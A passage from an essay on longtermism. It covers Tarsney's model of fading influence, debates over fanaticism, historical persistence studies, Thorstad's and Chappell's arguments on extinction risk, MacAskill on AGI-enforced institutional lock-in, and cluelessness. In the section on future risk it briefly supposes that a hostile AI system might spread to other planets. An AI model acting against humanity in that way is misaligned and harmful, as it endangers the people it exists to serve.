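Because the research's value varies with the inverse fourth power of r, making r ten times smaller makes the research 10,000 times more valuable. For the same reason, the threshold changes little when other figures change. In his 2019 talk, Tarsney compared the research with cash transfers worth 3,000 healthy life-years, and the threshold was 0.000182. Making the cash transfers more than three times as good lowered the threshold by only about a quarter.

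If r stays constant, the fading eventually outweighs the growth, however small r is, because e^(−rt) falls faster than t³ grows. Within the Milky Way, the expected benefit per year peaks at 3/r years and then declines. If r is 10⁻⁴, the peak comes after 30,000 years, when only about a third of the total expected benefit has arisen.

It is hard to say whether r will be below 0.000135. In 2003 Martin Rees gave humanity an even chance of surviving the century, which implies a risk of about 0.007 a year. Most of the more optimistic estimates Tarsney cites still imply at least 0.0001. For r to fall below the threshold, a far-future civilisation would have to be at least about as safe as the optimists think we are now. Tarsney finds this plausible but not obvious. He also doubts that replacement civilisations appear more than once in a million years, though plausible estimates of how often intelligent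 life arises in the universe differ by more than 200 orders of magnitude.

### Averaging over what we don't know

Each of these thresholds assumes a single value of r. Someone who is unsure about r should instead work out the value of the research at each possible rate and average the results, which gives most of the weight to the lowest rates. Suppose there is a 99.9 per cent chance that r is 10⁻³ and a 0.1 per cent chance that it is 10⁻⁶. After 10,000 years, the lower rate accounts for about 96 per cent of the chance that no ENE has happened, so a difference that has lasted that long has probably lasted because the rate is low.

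Tarsney asks only which possibilities it would be overconfident to rule out, because the result of using a full probability distribution for r would depend on guesses about its extremes. He thinks we should give at least a one in a thousand chance to large-scale space settlement and, if it happens, at least a one in a thousand chance to r being 10⁻⁶ or less. The combined chance is then at least one in a million. If r is 10⁻⁶, the research is worth 47 million units, so this possibility alone contributes about 47 units, or 470,000 healthy life-years. The two grants would tie if our credence in it fell to about one in 47 million.

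More exotic possibilities give much larger estimates. A civilisation might surround its stars with solar collectors that power computers running happy simulated minds. Tarsney values this at 10²⁰ units per star per year. If a civilisation that settles space has a one in a million chance of doing this, the research is worth at least 1,100 units even with r at 10⁻³. If we also allow for the chance that r is low, it is worth about 160 billion units. A reviewer of the paper suggested the chance of such a civilisation might be as small as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney thinks this is overconfident but admits he cannot prove it.

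The calculation also assumes that the other possible values of vₛ are not negative on average. A settled galaxy could contain more misery than happiness, or drift between good and bad periods until its expected value is close to zero. Tarsney replies that the good and the bad are unlikely to cancel almost exactly. This is a fair reply to someone who thinks they cancel, but it doesn't address the possibility that the bad would outweigh the good.

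### Tiny chances of enormous payoffs

The 47 units depend on a one in a million chance that the future takes the right form and a 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ chance that the grant saves it, which gives a joint probability of 2 × 10⁻²⁰. A foundation that made the grant would almost certainly achieve nothing, and would give up the chance to save about 333 people. Letting tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs decide what to do is called fanaticism, and many people who accept expected value in ordinary cases reject it here.

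Tarsney proposes a rough test of how far a choice depends on such probabilities. He lists each option's possible payoffs from worst to best, cuts the same amount of probability off both ends, and recalculates the expected values. The smaller the cut needed to change which option has the higher expected value, the more the choice depends on remote possibilities. On his pessimistic assumptions, a cut of around 10⁻¹⁸ or less might be enough to put public health ahead. If p is 10⁻⁷ and each of the favourable assumptions about space is more likely than not, the cut might have to be 10⁻⁸ or more. He does not know what size of cut should worry us.

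The answer also depends on whether we list how good the whole future might be or how much difference the grant might make. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, points out that humanity's survival has a middling probability, which a grant changes very slightly. If we list how good the whole future might be, removing the 47 units means ignoring roughly the best one in a million futures, rather than the best one in 10²⁰. And if a good future is likely whenever we survive, trimming the extremes makes almost no difference. Someone who trims them can be just as fanatical about very slightly reducing a 50 per cent risk of extinction.

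Tarsney looked for a more principled limit in an earlier paper, *Exceeding Expectations* (2018). One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. Few people would deny that we should choose an option that dominates. Taken alone, a long shot never dominates a sure benefit, because the sure benefit is more likely to do at least a little good. But the total value of the world also depends on many things we cannot affect and know little about.

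Suppose this background value could lie anywhere in a vast range, with no sharp limits. Adding one unit slightly raises the chance that the total passes any given level, and adding 100 units raises it about 100 times as much. A one in ten chance of 100 units therefore raises the chance of passing each level more than a sure unit does, so it dominates. Tarsney shows that with enough background uncertainty, an option with higher expected value dominates its rivals. This takes more uncertainty when the option's advantage rests on a smaller chance of a larger payoff, and in extreme cases we may refuse the gamble. He applies this to existential risk and concludes that our background uncertainty is probably large enough to require us to follow expected value. But he calls such cases borderline because other reasonable estimates could reverse this conclusion.

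Some philosophers think we should follow expected value even in extreme cases. In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson sets out an argument that starts with saving one life for certain. A 99.9999 per cent chance of saving ten billion lives seems better. Multiplying that probability by 0.999999 again in return for vastly more lives seems better still, and so on. After about 45 million such trades, the chance of saving anyone is below 2 × 10⁻²⁰. If each trade is an improvement, and if betterness carries over from step to step, the last gamble is better than saving one life for certain. Wilkinson grants that a critic may reject one of the trades, but the critic must then accept that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a tiny drop in probability.

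Wilkinson also distrusts the intuition against fanaticism, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of catastrophic loss. This is a good reason to doubt our instincts about tiny chances, but people who misjudge 1 per cent could also trust a calculation that involves 10⁻²⁰ too readily.

A rule that forbids fanaticism altogether also has a problem, which Tarsney presents in the 2023 paper. Suppose I always accept a certain gain of one unit, even if it comes with a one in a thousand chance of losing any amount. Exactly one of 1,000 equally likely events will occur, and I start with 1,001 units whichever it is. I then accept 1,000 trades. Each adds one unit whatever happens but takes away 1,001 units if one particular event occurs, a different event for each trade. Whichever event occurs, I gain 1,000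 units in total and lose 1,001, so I am certain to end up worse off, although I preferred making each trade to refusing it. Tarsney suggests a middle position, on which rationality neither always requires fanatical choices nor always forbids them.

### Tarsney's conclusions

Tarsney concludes that if we maximise expected value whatever the odds, the case for reducing existential risk survives the objection that our influence fades. On some plausible views of the world, however, it survives only because of minuscule probabilities, so people who distrust arguments that rely on such small probabilities still have a reason to resist it. Tarsney also concludes that the case is much harder to make, though not impossible, if humanity never settles other stars.

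He also concludes that longtermists should prioritise differences that are hard to undo and unlikely to arise later anyway. This favours preventing extinction over reforming institutions or values. In the range where the fourth-power rule applies, if r were ten times higher for a reform than for preventing extinction, the reform would have to be 10,000 times better in some other way to make up for it.

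Tarsney suggests that we should perhaps be longtermists on a scale of thousands or millions of years, not billions or trillions. If r is 10⁻⁵, 99 per cent of the research's value arises within a million years. This fits awkwardly with his argument from uncertainty. If a one in a million credence in an r of 10⁻⁶ is enough to settle the choice between the grants, then the same credence in an r of 10⁻⁸ should count for far more. It would contribute about 449,000 units, most of them more than 100 million years from now. He says we would have substantial reason to care about the future billions of years away if we gave substantial probability to very low rates, but for someone who maximises expected value, a tiny probability would be enough. A limit of a few million years therefore makes more sense for people who are unwilling to base their decisions on the least likely and most stable futures.

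## Do the effects of present actions last, and can we tell whether they are good?

Two things can stop us from predictably improving the far future. The difference an action makes may disappear, as when a bombed city grows back to the size it would have reached without the war. Or the difference may last, but the people choosing the action can't tell whether it will be good or bad. Tarsney models the first problem with "exogenous nullifying events" (ENEs), which erase the difference an action made, but he had no data on how often this happens over thousands of years. Historians and economists can at least look for effects that have lasted for centuries.

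### Effects that lasted for centuries

In *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita*, Dell (2010) studied a system of forced labour that Spain imposed on parts of Peru and Bolivia in 1573 and that ended in 1812. More than 200 indigenous communities had to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, while communities across a boundary sent nobody. Dell compared districts on either side of a stretch of this boundary where the terrain was similar. Tax rates and populations had also been similar there just before 1573. Nearly two centuries after the system ended, households in the districts that had supplied workers consumed about 25 per cent less, and stunted growth was about 6 percentage points more common among their children.

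The economist Morgan Kelly doubts many findings of this type. Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, so 250 towns do not provide 250 independent pieces of evidence. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, Conley and Kelly (2024) generated pairs of unrelated random patterns across a map of 250 towns, with similar values for nearby towns. A test that ignored this similarity should have found a significant link between the two patterns in about 5 per cent of the simulations, but it found one in 38 per cent.

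Conley and Kelly then reanalysed a leading result from each of 30 published studies, allowing for regional trends and for similarity between neighbours. Only two results remained significant at the 5 per cent level, and two more at the 10 per cent level. Kelly had earlier checked 25 studies in *Understanding Persistence* and found that controlling for regional trends typically reduced the estimated effects by more than half. Conley and Kelly mention Dell's work as a notable example of the literature but say they are not trying to disprove individual studies. They add that an insignificant result doesn't show that history had no effect, because the data may be too poor to tell. Their criticism therefore removes much of the evidence that effects last for centuries, but it doesn't show that effects usually fade.

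Even if Dell's estimate is right, the effect would have been very hard to predict in 1573. Dell traces the gap in living standards mainly to land ownership. Spanish officials restricted large estates in the districts that supplied workers, because the estates would have competed with the mines for labour. Elsewhere, landowners with secure property and political connections got roads built that small farmers still use to reach markets. A critic of forced labour in 1573 could easily have foreseen that it would harm the miners. To foresee the later gap, the critic would also have had to anticipate an independent Peru and its land laws, and to see that large estates would help their neighbours, although a well-known theory of Latin American history holds that unequal land ownership made the region poorer.

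Researchers identify lasting effects in hindsight, once they can see which ones survived. Someone choosing an action today has to predict whether its effects will last, and the effects of many actions will disappear.

### Why large long-run effects may be rare

In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad (2021) argues that few of the options people face have expected long-term benefits large enough to outweigh every short-term consideration. One reason is that the probability of an effect may fall faster than its size grows. For example, if an action's long-run effects follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation equal to saving ten lives, the chance that it does as much good as saving 50 lives is less than one in a million. The chance of an astronomical benefit is then too small to matter.

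Thorstad cites studies of American bombing in Japan and Vietnam as evidence that large effects are rare. Half a century later, the most and least heavily bombed areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. This is good evidence that local economies can recover from enormous shocks, but weaker evidence about changes to the whole world, such as the spread of nuclear weapons. Using the bell curve also means assuming that extreme effects are very rare, which is the point a longtermist would dispute.

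Possible benefits and harms may also cancel out. A careless driver might kill the future founder of a world government, or the founder's chief opponent. Thorstad thinks that when we know very little about an action's long-run effects, our probabilities for good and bad ones should be nearly symmetrical. Rome's destruction of Carthage changed the course of Western history, and it is still hard to say whether the change was for the better.

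We may also fail to find the few options that would have large long-run benefits. For example, treating seventeen particular children for blindness, on exactly the right days, might greatly improve the course of history. A donor with $5,000 has no way to find those children, and must choose among a handful of charities whose long-run effects are much less certain.

Thorstad accepts that there are exceptions, such as a survey that found about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre wide, at a cost of $70 million. We understand asteroid orbits and impacts well, and extinction would be permanent. He assumes one such impact every 6,000 centuries, a one in a million chance that an undetected one would cause extinction, and at least 10¹³ future lives. He puts the cost at about $7 per expected future life, but his assumptions imply about $42,000, which is more than it costs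 to save a life today. However, 10¹³ is the lowest estimate he cites, and with 10¹⁵ future lives the cost falls to about $420, so the example still supports longtermism if the future is large enough, but not on his lowest estimate.

In a talk on the same paper, Thorstad said that longtermism probably holds for a philanthropist today who is free to support any cause, so his conclusion is not a complete rejection of longtermism.

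### What surviving one more century is worth

Preventing extinction looks like the clearest case of a lasting effect, but Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, shows that it may be worth surprisingly little. Let q be the probability that humanity dies out in any given century, and let v be the value of each century it survives. If both stay constant, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − q) + v(1 − q)² + v(1 − q)³ + … = v(1 − q)/q

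If q is 20 per cent, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. Now suppose an action cuts this century's risk by a fraction f, from q to (1 − f)q, and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises our chance of surviving the century by fq. If we do survive, we gain v for this century and v(1 − q)/q for the centuries that may follow, which together make v/q. The action is therefore worth

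fq × v/q = fv

Even eliminating this century's risk would be worth no more than one century of human life. Halving a 20 per cent risk is worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk, because a higher risk leaves more to prevent but also a shorter future to save.

If Earth produces 6 billion healthy life-years a year, as Tarsney assumes, then v, the value of a century of human life, is 600 billion healthy life-years. A $1 million grant would match the 10,000 healthy life-years from vitamin A supplements if it cut this century's extinction risk by about one part in 60 million. So the result doesn't show that preventing extinction is a poor use of money. Thorstad allows that some of this work may be worth funding for the sake of people alive today.

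Reducing the risk to humanity is worth more if the value of each century grows over time, especially if the risk is low. If that value grows with the cube of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times the value of this century when the risk per century is 20 per cent, and 75 million times when it is 0.2 per cent. People who think humanity is in great danger therefore have a weaker case for protecting the far future, unless they also think the danger will pass.

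Many of them do think so. Suppose the risk stays at q for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is then worth

fv[1 − (1 − q)^N] + fq(1 − q)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s

The second term can be very large, because surviving the dangerous period gives us a long, safe future. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when q is 20 per cent.

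| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 3.0v | 0.1v |

The risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. Thorstad considers several reasons to expect this and finds them inconclusive. Settling other planets would mainly reduce natural risks, which Toby Ord put at one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risks combined. A hostile AI system might also reach the other planets. Richer societies may spend more on safety, but they may also invent more dangerous technologies, and governments have little incentive to pay for protection that mostly benefits other countries and later generations.

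Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, replies that even an inconclusive case for a safer future can decide the matter. If there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent and a 1 per cent chance that it falls to 0.01 per cent after two centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 1.7v on average. That is 17 times what it would be worth if the risk were certain to stay constant. Tarsney's results depend on low values of r for the same reason.

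In a comment on Chappell's essay, Toby Crisford objected that expecting a vast future requires absurd confidence that we will survive each distant century. He withdrew the objection after working through an example in which the risk in the Nth century is 1/N. The chance of lasting that long then falls only in proportion to 1/N, so the expected number of centuries is a sum like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit.

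Chappell is right that a best guess about future risk is not enough to show that the expected value is low. But the 1 per cent figure also needs justification. A figure that sounds modest may be far too high for a claim about millions of years, and people often choose such figures without considering how much depends on them.

### Could advanced AI make institutions permanent?

William MacAskill thinks changes other than extinction could last just as long. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he looks for changes that could easily have gone differently, would last for a meaningful part of civilisation's lifetime, and would predictably affect how good the future is. He accepts that societies have always been changing, but compares this to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot.

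In the past, rulers have died, their successors have had other values, and rivals or new technologies have overturned their institutions. MacAskill argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a human's, could remove these sources of change. He describes how a dominant government might make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, give the AGI control over military and police systems, and store copies of it in several places so that no single attack could destroy them all. As the working systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check that they still had the same goals.

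Other technologies might help by letting rulers live indefinitely or choose the values of the beings that came after them. If star systems were much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settled them first could keep them. A government would not need all these advantages at the start. If it could hold power for ten years, it might use that time to secure another twenty, and then another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

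He also thinks human extinction is less of a special case than it seems, because another civilisation might replace ours. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not build a civilisation on Earth. If none did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. Preventing human extinction might then be worth, for example, 75 per cent less than if nobody could replace us.

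If MacAskill is right, historical evidence about how long institutions last is a poor guide to the future. But his argument depends on AGI that reliably keeps the goals its makers chose, and on a government powerful enough to install it and keep out rivals. A system rigid enough to last might also fail to cope with a new danger. And even if someone will be able to make institutions last indefinitely, a donor today may not be able to influence which ones they choose. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States may have shaped the very long-term future, if institutions enforced by AGI preserve their liberal values, but they could not have planned for that in 1787.

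### When we cannot tell good effects from bad

The longer an effect lasts, the more important it is to know whether it is good. Schwitzgebel argues in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism* that we cannot justifiably expect anything we do now to have a non-negligible good influence a billion or more years from now. Part of his argument is that good effects are likely to fade. Even if we secured a safe future with good values, a 1 per cent chance of losing it every million years would leave only a 0.004 per cent chance that it lasted a billion years. Chappell's reply applies here too, since the rate of loss might be much lower.

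Schwitzgebel's other main argument is that we do not know which actions would help, which he supports with an invented case for human extinction. Suppose Earth is worth X a year with humans and other thriving species, and X/100 with the other species alone. Suppose also that humanity will destroy itself in 10,000 years and damage the planet so badly that Earth is worth only X/200 a year afterwards. Over a billion years, the total would be about 5 million X. If humans instead peacefully stopped having children now, the total would be about 10 million X, so on these figures humanity should die out for the sake of other species, such as dolphins.

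Schwitzgebel also imagines a nuclear war that has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but frightens the survivors into being more careful. If the risk of extinction then falls from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent per century, humanity's overall chance of surviving 10,000 years rises from 13.3 per cent to 14.0 per cent. He argues that such stories are easy to invent, and that we have no good way to show that the longtermist's story is more plausible. He doesn't want anyone to act on the stories he invents.

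The obvious reply is that the good and bad possibilities are very unlikely to cancel out exactly. If preventing a war has a 50.1 per cent chance of adding a trillion good lives and a 49.9 per cent chance of preventing the same number, it adds 2 billion lives in expectation. Schwitzgebel anticipates this reply and suggests that, without adequate evidence, we should either treat the distant effects as exactly balanced or accept that expected value calculations do not work for such questions.

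Whether exact balance is reasonable depends on why we are ignorant. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes simple cases from complex ones. Helping someone across the road is a simple case. It may delay a driver, change when a couple conceives a child, and so change who is born. That child might become a tyrant, but for every such story about helping, there is an equally likely one about not helping. We have no evidence that the remote effects favour either action, so it is reasonable to treat them as cancelling and to help the person.

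A donation for anti-malarial bed nets is a complex case. The nets save children's lives, which may make the population larger or lead parents to have fewer children. A larger population might produce more ideas or put more pressure on resources. Foreign aid might free a government to improve other services or let it neglect them. We have specific reasons to expect both good and bad effects, and we do not know how to weigh them. Nothing about the evidence makes these reasons balance exactly, so the objection about coincidence is much stronger here. Schwitzgebel's nuclear war example is also a complex case.

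### Choosing with imprecise probabilities

Someone who gives up exact balance but cannot weigh the evidence may decide that a whole range of probabilities is reasonable, with nothing favouring one figure over another. In *Maximal Cluelessness* (2021), Andreas Mogensen combines this idea with a rule that allows us to choose an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value on every reasonable assignment of probabilities. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, with Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to seriously ill children. If their indirect long-run effects matter most and are deeply uncertain, we may be unable to say that giving to the malaria charity is better.

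The same reasoning applies to Tarsney's choice between research on pathogens and vitamin A supplements. Suppose the research is anywhere from 20 units worse to 46 units better than the supplements, depending on which reasonable set of probabilities we use. Neither grant is better on every set, so the rule permits either. This differs from a tie, which one extra unit of good would settle. If the supplements did twice as much immediate good, the range would shift by only one unit, to between 21 units worse and 45 units better, and the grants would still be unranked.

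Many people will find it hard to accept that they have no more reason to fund bed nets than to grant wishes. They could insist on precise probabilities, but then they would have to explain why one figure is better than another that fits the evidence equally well. They could use a different rule, such as averaging the highest and lowest expected values, but the result would depend on exactly where the range ended. Thorstad's argument offers another response for everyday choices. If an action's expected long-run effects are small on every reasonable assignment of probabilities, we can still act on its immediate effects without knowing whether the long-run effects are good.

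### Possibilities nobody has conceived

Even a range of probabilities normally covers only outcomes that someone has thought of. Someone who donated to physics research in 1890 could not have listed nuclear weapons among the possible results. In the essay series *The challenge of unawareness for impartial altruist action guidance* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we similarly have not conceived of some far-future outcomes and can describe others only vaguely, so we may learn little about which of two actions is better overall by comparing the outcomes we can list. DiGiovanni concludes that people who care impartially about all consequences should often suspend judgement about which action is better.

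One reply is that the unknown possibilities are as likely to favour one action as the other, as in Greaves's simple cases. This reply works if we have no idea how an action affects them. It is less convincing when we know the action will change how fast technology develops or who has power, since those changes probably affect which unforeseen events occur.

A stronger reply extends Chappell's point about cluelessness in general. We have some reason to expect good education and sound government to help the future and a global nuclear war to harm it, and much less reason to expect the reverse. If we give some credence to the view that we are clueless and some to the view that these expectations are justified, we should act on the second, because the first gives us no reason to choose one action over another.

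In a comment on the essay, DiGiovanni answers that this may work against someone with precise probabilities, but not against someone with imprecise expectations. Suppose an action is worth 10 units on one view and anything from −100 to 100 on another. If we weight the views equally, the action is worth anything from −45 to 55, so we still cannot tell whether it is better than doing nothing.

Chappell's reply would succeed if the range were narrower, for example from −5 to 5, because the action would then be worth between 2.5 and 7.5 units. The dispute is therefore about how much the range should widen to account for possibilities we haven't thought of. Past surprises are some evidence, and they have not made it foolish to prefer peace to war over a few generations. But nobody has seen how such preferences turn out over a million years, and DiGiovanni's argument is strongest when we count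 consequences that far away.
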